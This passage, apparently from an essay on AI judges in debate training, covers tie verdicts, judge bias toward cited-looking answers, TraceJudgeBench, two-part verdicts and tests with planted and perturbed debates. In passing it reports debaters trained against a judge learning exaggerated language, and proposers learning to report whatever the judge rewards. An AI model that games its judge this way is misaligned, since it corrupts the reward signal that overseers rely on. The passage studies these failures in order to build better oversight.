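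The judges that Radharapu and colleagues tested also tended to name winners. They declared a tie in only a third of debates, though the questions were chosen largely because people disagree about them. Some credit for pluralistic verdicts might correct that tendency, but reinforcement learning doesn't stop once the judge gives a sensible mixture of verdicts. If a judge with certain beliefs earns a reward of 0.65 for calling both answers defensible and 0.60 for naming A, training keeps favouring the first verdict until the judge gives it nearly every time it holds those beliefs.

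Partial credit may also be fair. If a verdict that leaves out a small strength gap is really half as useful as a complete one, it deserves half credit, and the judge in the example is right to give it. This defence is reasonable for close questions, where the reader loses little. It is much weaker for global warming, because a reader who hears that both explanations are defensible has learned something false. A single value of s gives both omissions the same credit.

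Covering several views is also different from hedging. Javed and colleagues' measure partly reflects this, since a response that describes an opposing view can avoid the hedging label by strongly refuting that view. A verdict on global warming could therefore describe the case for natural causes and refute it without hedging.

The same measure is too strict for Newcomb's problem. If a verdict presented both arguments and concluded that "one box" has somewhat better support, it would count as hedging because it mentions an opposing view without refuting it, even though it says which answer is better supported and by roughly how much. Developers should therefore record whether a verdict mentions an unrefuted opposing view separately from whether it commits to an answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro hedged for 28.6% of groups but failed to affirm a right for only 2.4%, so it must often have described an opposing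 view and still answered yes. A judge penalised for every mention of a rival answer would learn to leave out objections that readers need to check its conclusion.

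## Telling a justified tie from a lost difference

A judge can declare a tie because two answers have equal support, or because it missed a difference between them. The verdict looks the same in both cases, so to tell them apart, researchers need pairs of answers whose relative quality they already know. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (Zhao, Wang and Chen, 2026) introduces a set of such pairs, called TraceJudgeBench.

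### Three meanings of a tie

AI judges tend to prefer answers that look well sourced. Zhao and colleagues copied an answer and gave the copy source titles, citation markers and repeated snippets of evidence, but no new information. On one set of questions, GPT-5.5 preferred the copy in 85.8% of comparisons, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 50.9% and DeepSeek V4-Flash in 47.2%. Telling the judge to ignore citations is the obvious remedy, and TraceJudgeBench tests whether that instruction also makes the judge ignore real differences.

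A tie means something different in each of three kinds of pair:

- **Equivalent pairs** have the same content and differ only in their citations, so a tie is correct.
- **Soft pairs** give the same right answer and the same main evidence, but one is slightly more specific. A tie is a reasonable expression of doubt.
- **Moderate pairs** give the same right answer, but one leaves out a necessary step. A tie loses a real difference.

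In one moderate pair, the question is where the descendants of the Black Seminoles settled. Both answers give Coahuila, Mexico. Only one explains how the Black Seminoles are connected to the Mascogos, the group that the evidence describes, but the other, weaker answer has the citations.

Two people checked 100 soft and 100 moderate pairs without knowing which answer was meant to be better. The pairs came from HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several documents. Both preferred the more complete answer in 91 of the moderate pairs, and the other 9 were ties. Of the soft pairs, 96 were ties.

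### How stricter instructions create ties

The experimenters gave the judges five increasingly strict instructions. The table shows how often each judge declared a tie on the moderate pairs, where a tie is usually a mistake.

| Level | Instruction | GPT-5.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | DeepSeek V4-Flash | Qwen2.5-14B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Choose the better answer, or a tie | 0% | 0% | 0.5% | 0% | 0% |
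| 2 | Don't prefer an answer just because it looks cited | 0% | 2.5% | 3% | 2% | 0.5% |
| 3 | Ignore citations, length and polish unless they add something necessary | 1% | 9% | 17% | 10% | 3% |
| 4 | Judge correctness first, then use completeness and specificity as tiebreakers | 1% | 28.5% | 21% | 8% | 57% |
| 5 | Declare a tie if both final answers are correct | 98% | 89% | 85% | 74.5% | 48% |

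The fifth instruction tells judges to ignore differences in support, so judges who declare ties under it are mostly just following the instruction. Ties under the fourth are more revealing because it tells judges to use those differences. GPT-5.5 did so almost every time, but Claude and DeepSeek often declared a tie anyway.

The percentages in the table count individual comparisons, and each judge saw every pair in both orders. If each pair is counted once, Claude declared ties on 42% of the moderate pairs at the fourth level and DeepSeek on 33%, compared with 9% for people. Only about five of each judge's ties were on pairs that people also called ties.

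The two ways of counting also imply that Claude tied in only one of the two orders on at least 27 of its 42 pairs, and DeepSeek on at least 24 of its 33. If developers accepted only ties that appeared in both orders, at most 15 of Claude's and 9 of DeepSeek's would remain. Zhao and colleagues did not test this rule, which might also remove some justified ties.

Testing judges only on easy cases would miss the problem, because the three commercial judges still chose the right answer at least 93% of the time when the other was plainly wrong. The size of the loss also depends on the material. On 50 moderate pairs about financial reports, Claude chose the better answer in 94% of comparisons at the fourth level, while DeepSeek did so in 46%.

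*LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (2026) found a similar trade-off with simpler material. Its answers met a known number of requirements, so the experimenters knew which pairs were equal and how large the other gaps were. A stricter prompt stopped a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters from preferring one of two equal answers, which it had previously done 25.8% of the time. But the model then detected the smallest real gap only 50% of the time, down from 94%, and called the gaps it missed ties.

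These percentages don't apply directly to contested questions, because the soft and moderate pairs in TraceJudgeBench always agree on the final answer, while debaters on Newcomb's problem defend opposite answers. But the experiments show that an instruction meant to make a judge fairer can also make it less able to recognise when one side is stronger.

### Removing presentation before judging

Zhao and colleagues recovered nearly all the lost differences by splitting the judge's work into two steps:

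1. A model rewrites both answers as records with fixed fields: the final answer, supporting facts, links in the reasoning, missing support, unsupported claims and remaining uncertainty. It leaves out citations and source titles.
2. The judge compares the records without seeing the original answers.

With this method, the five judges chose the better answer in 96.5% to 100% of comparisons on the moderate pairs. The method used about four times as many tokens as a single judgment and cost five to six times as much, or about $19 to $22 per thousand comparisons with GPT-5.5. The rewriting step can introduce errors. Much of the judging may also happen in that step, because it involves deciding what support is missing. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the high recovery rate doesn't show how much the second step contributes.

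In a debate, the records could list each side's arguments and the objections it had and hadn't answered. This would remove the exaggerated language that critics learned to use in Kenton and colleagues' experiment. But the dispute over Newcomb's problem is mostly about whether replies answer objections, so the model that wrote the records could settle the debate before the judge saw it. Nobody is known to have tried such records in debate training.

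### Comparing answers directly or scoring them separately

A judge that scores each answer separately can give two answers the same score even when it would prefer one in a direct comparison. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026), GPT-5 rated replies to questions from Chatbot Arena from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 different scores. On 7,000 pairs of replies, the separate scores tied 59.8% of the time. When GPT-5 compared the same replies directly, with ties still allowed, it declared a tie only 3.9% of the time.

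In 3,662 of the pairs with equal scores, one reply had a higher reference rating. Direct comparison produced a winner in 97.9% of these and was right 78.5% of the time. Its accuracy rose from 66.3% on the smallest rating gaps to 94.1% on the largest. Many of the tied pairs therefore contained differences that GPT-5 could detect. Some of the ties that Radharapu and colleagues recorded when judges scored arguments separately may have the same cause.

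Direct comparison can also produce false differences. Landesberg's figures appear to imply that about 520 of the pairs with equal scores also had equal reference ratings, and that GPT-5 still picked a winner in at least three-fifths of those. The advantage of direct comparison disappeared when the judge had to find the best of four replies. In a trial with 40 prompts, separate scores achieved 79.8% of the possible improvement over a random choice, while comparing every pair achieved 68.6%.

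Some ties only mean that a judge contradicted itself. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026) had models compare passages for their relevance to a search, and counted a tie when swapping the order of the passages changed a model's preference. These ties made up about 24% to 45% of the results, depending on the model. In a debate, developers should record such a reversal as an unstable verdict, because it doesn't show that both answers are defensible.

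### A two-part verdict

At TraceJudgeBench's fifth level, a tie correctly reports that both answers are right but hides the fact that one has better support. A debate judge could avoid this with a two-part verdict, which states which answers are defensible and how strong each one is. The procedure would use separate judgments for the first part and a direct comparison for the second:

1. The judge considers each answer separately and decides whether it survives the objections.
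2. The judge compares the answers directly, in both orders, and rates the support for each from 0 to 1.
3. The verdict reports both results, along with the arguments that decided them.

One precedent is *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), a test of reward models that includes 102 prompts with several right answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A reward model does well if it scores every right answer above every wrong one and the gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the spread among the right ones. Scores on this part ranged from 67 to 91 out of 100 among the leading models the paper lists.

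Malik and colleagues treat a strong preference among right answers as arbitrary, which makes sense when the answers are "red" and "green". But on a contested question, one defensible answer may have better support than another. A two-part verdict should report that difference, and the reward should not penalise it for doing so.

Suppose a judge reaches these verdicts on the two running examples. The strengths are invented.

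| Question | Defensible answers | Strengths | Strength gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | One box, two boxes | One box 0.7, two boxes 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Cause of warming | Human activity | Human activity 0.95, natural causes 0.05 | 0.9 |

In the game between a proposer and a critic, the proposer would commit to its own two-part verdict before the debate. Let F be the F0.5 score of its list of defensible answers, using the judge's list as the reference set. Let e be the difference between the strength gap it claims and the one the judge finds, with a maximum of 1. The proposer's score is then

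S = F × (1 − e).

As before, the proposer receives 2S − 1 and the critic 1 − 2S. The last two columns compare this reward with one that depends only on the list.

| Question | Proposer's claim | Reward for the list alone | Reward for both parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | Both defensible, one box ahead by 0.1 | +1.00 | +1.00 |
| Newcomb's problem | Both defensible and equally strong | +1.00 | +0.80 |
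| Newcomb's problem | Only one box defensible, ahead by 0.9 | +0.67 | −0.67 |
| Cause of warming | Only human activity defensible, ahead by 0.9 | +1.00 | +1.00 |
| Cause of warming | Both defensible, human activity ahead by 0.9 | +0.11 | +0.11 |
| Cause of warming | Both defensible and equally strong | +0.11 | −0.89 |

For the last claim, F is 0.56 and e is 0.9, so the score is 0.56 × 0.1 = 0.056 and the reward is −0.89. Calling both explanations of the warming equally strong now reduces the proposer's reward almost as much as losing an ordinary debate. On Newcomb's problem, leaving out a small gap reduces the reward by only 0.2.

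Multiplying the two parts prevents an accurate strength gap from making up for a bad list. If developers averaged them, a proposer that called natural causes defensible but far weaker would earn +0.56 instead of +0.11.

The judge's bias can still affect the reward, because the proposer learns to report whatever gap the judge sees. The strengths also have no fixed scale, so one judge's 0.1 may be another's 0.3. Calculating them from a graph of the arguments wouldn't remove the bias if the judge draws the graph. And a judge that earns partial credit for safe verdicts could still hedge in either part.

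The debaters' instructions would have to change too. Carro and colleagues told their debaters that winning was the primary objective and that they could not concede or abandon their assigned statement. Under those rules, a debater can't admit that its answer is defensible but weaker. No known debate training run has used a two-part verdict.

### Planted questions

Developers could check a judge by mixing in debates for which they already know the right verdict:

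1. Prepare some debates with a known strength gap and others in which the two sides are balanced.
2. Mix them with ordinary debates, without telling the judge which is which.
3. Measure the precision and recall of the judge's ties.
4. Repeat the test during training with new questions.

Here, precision is the share of the judge's ties that are justified, and recall is the share of balanced debates in which the judge declares a tie. On the moderate pairs at TraceJudgeBench's fourth level, Claude's ties had 12% precision and about 56% recall, measured against the human ties.

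Precision depends on how many planted debates are balanced. If the soft pairs were added to the moderate ones, Claude's precision would rise to about 70% without any change in its behaviour. Developers should therefore also report how often the judge declares a tie when there is a real gap.

Questions with known gaps are fairly easy to find. For example, the COVID-19 and climate claims that Rahman and colleagues used have known answers. But a judge may recognise a familiar claim and answer from memory, so a good result wouldn't show that the judge had followed the debate.

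Developers will find it harder to confirm that two sides are balanced when the question is contested, because nobody can certify that the arguments on Newcomb's problem, for example, are equally strong. They could invent a case in which two equally reliable witnesses contradict each other. That would test whether the judge recognises balanced evidence, but not whether it recognises two defensible philosophical positions.

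Good examples with planted errors take work to write. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) describes a test of AI judges with 2,092 items containing deliberate errors. After up to three more attempts, 431 errors were still not subtle enough, and one of the researchers reviewed all of these by hand. Removing them changed no judge's result by more than 2.4 percentage points.

Confirming a small gap with human judges can also require many judgments. In Lee's analysis of votes between chatbots, a 90% chance of detecting one of the weaker preferences required 186 judgments when ties were left out and 300 when each tie counted as half a vote for each side.

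One test before training isn't enough. In Kenton and colleagues' experiment, the judge became worse at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones as the debaters trained against it. A deliberately weakened judge with an extra round of debate started out worse at this and declined at a similar rate. Developers could keep testing with planted questions during training and pause if the precision or recall of ties fell too far, but this is also untested in debate training.

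### Perturbation tests

Developers can test a judge without knowing the right verdict by changing a debate and checking whether its verdict moves in the right direction. These changes are called perturbations. For Newcomb's problem, the procedure could be:

1. Record the judge's two-part verdict on the original debate.
2. Remove the reply that the predictor had already left the opaque box empty for people who take both boxes. The strength of "two boxes" should fall.
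3. Restore the reply and strengthen it. The strength of "two boxes" should not fall.
4. Reword both sides without changing their arguments, then swap the speaking order. The verdict should stay the same.

The last step matters because in Rahman and colleagues' debates, GPT-4o's accuracy as a judge depended partly on whether the debater with the right answer spoke first.

Developers could weaken an argument by replacing it with a fallacy. *Truth or Sophistry?* (2026) defines fallacies such as circular reasoning and personal attacks, and lists criteria that annotators use to check each example. The fallacy should replace a good argument, because adding it to a sound case would leave the good arguments just as strong.

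Not every perturbation has to change the judge's list of defensible answers, but the strengths may change even when the list doesn't. If one side loses its main argument and both the list and the strengths stay the same, the judge is probably not evaluating that argument.

*MAWILE* (2026) presents a tool for testing judges with perturbations of this kind. More accurate judges were often better at noticing meaningful damage, but not necessarily better at ignoring irrelevant changes. A judge can also pass every test while consistently applying the wrong standard. For example, a judge that always underrates the case for taking two boxes could still lower its rating when that case is damaged. The language models that write the perturbations can also make mistakes.

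It is also hard to say how far a verdict should move. In *Measuring LLM Trust Allocation Across Conflicting Software Artifacts* (2026), models correctly identified which part of a software package the experimenters had damaged. But their overall quality scores fell by only 0.11 to 0.16, from starting values between about 0.56 and 0.71. A debate judge might likewise notice that an argument has failed but barely change its verdict. Developers should therefore compare the judge's assessment of each argument with the strength it gives the answer. Researchers have tried this comparison on judges and other evaluators, but no known debate training run uses it.

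### Instructions that penalise false equivalence

Developers could also tell the judge that treating a weak answer as equal to a strong one is an error, even if the verdict describes both sides politely and accurately. To declare a tie, the judge would have to name its grounds and check that the evidence does not clearly favour one side.

In *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026) wrote similar standards for AI responses about the news, with help from experts in politics and journalism. A response fails if it presents strongly and weakly supported claims as equivalent, or if it uses the language of nuance to disguise a one-sided answer. An AI judge applying the full standards agreed well with experts on 159 test cases (F1 = 0.86). The experiment didn't test the rule about false equivalence separately, so it doesn't show how much that rule helped.

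The reference labels in that test also had to be either "neutral" or "not neutral". Senior experts settled disagreements, and a majority vote decided cases that a larger group could not resolve. Goldfarb and colleagues acknowledge that this removes meaningful ambiguity. A debate judge trained on such labels might learn to avoid false balance on global warming without learning to recognise a contested question like Newcomb's problem.

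Some models may not need the instruction on settled scientific questions. *Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) found that none of its three models retreated towards false balance when users expressed scepticism about science. A Llama model instead used almost three times as much language asserting the scientific consensus. This change barely registered on a scale from 0 to 3 but was clear on finer measures. Developers who penalised false equivalence would need to check that the judge was weighing the evidence and not just stating its conclusions more forcefully.

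The instruction could also make the judge invent a gap on Newcomb's problem to avoid a penalty. A balanced version would penalise false gaps as well as false ties. Developers could compare the judge's performance on planted questions with and without this version. No known debate training run has tested either version.
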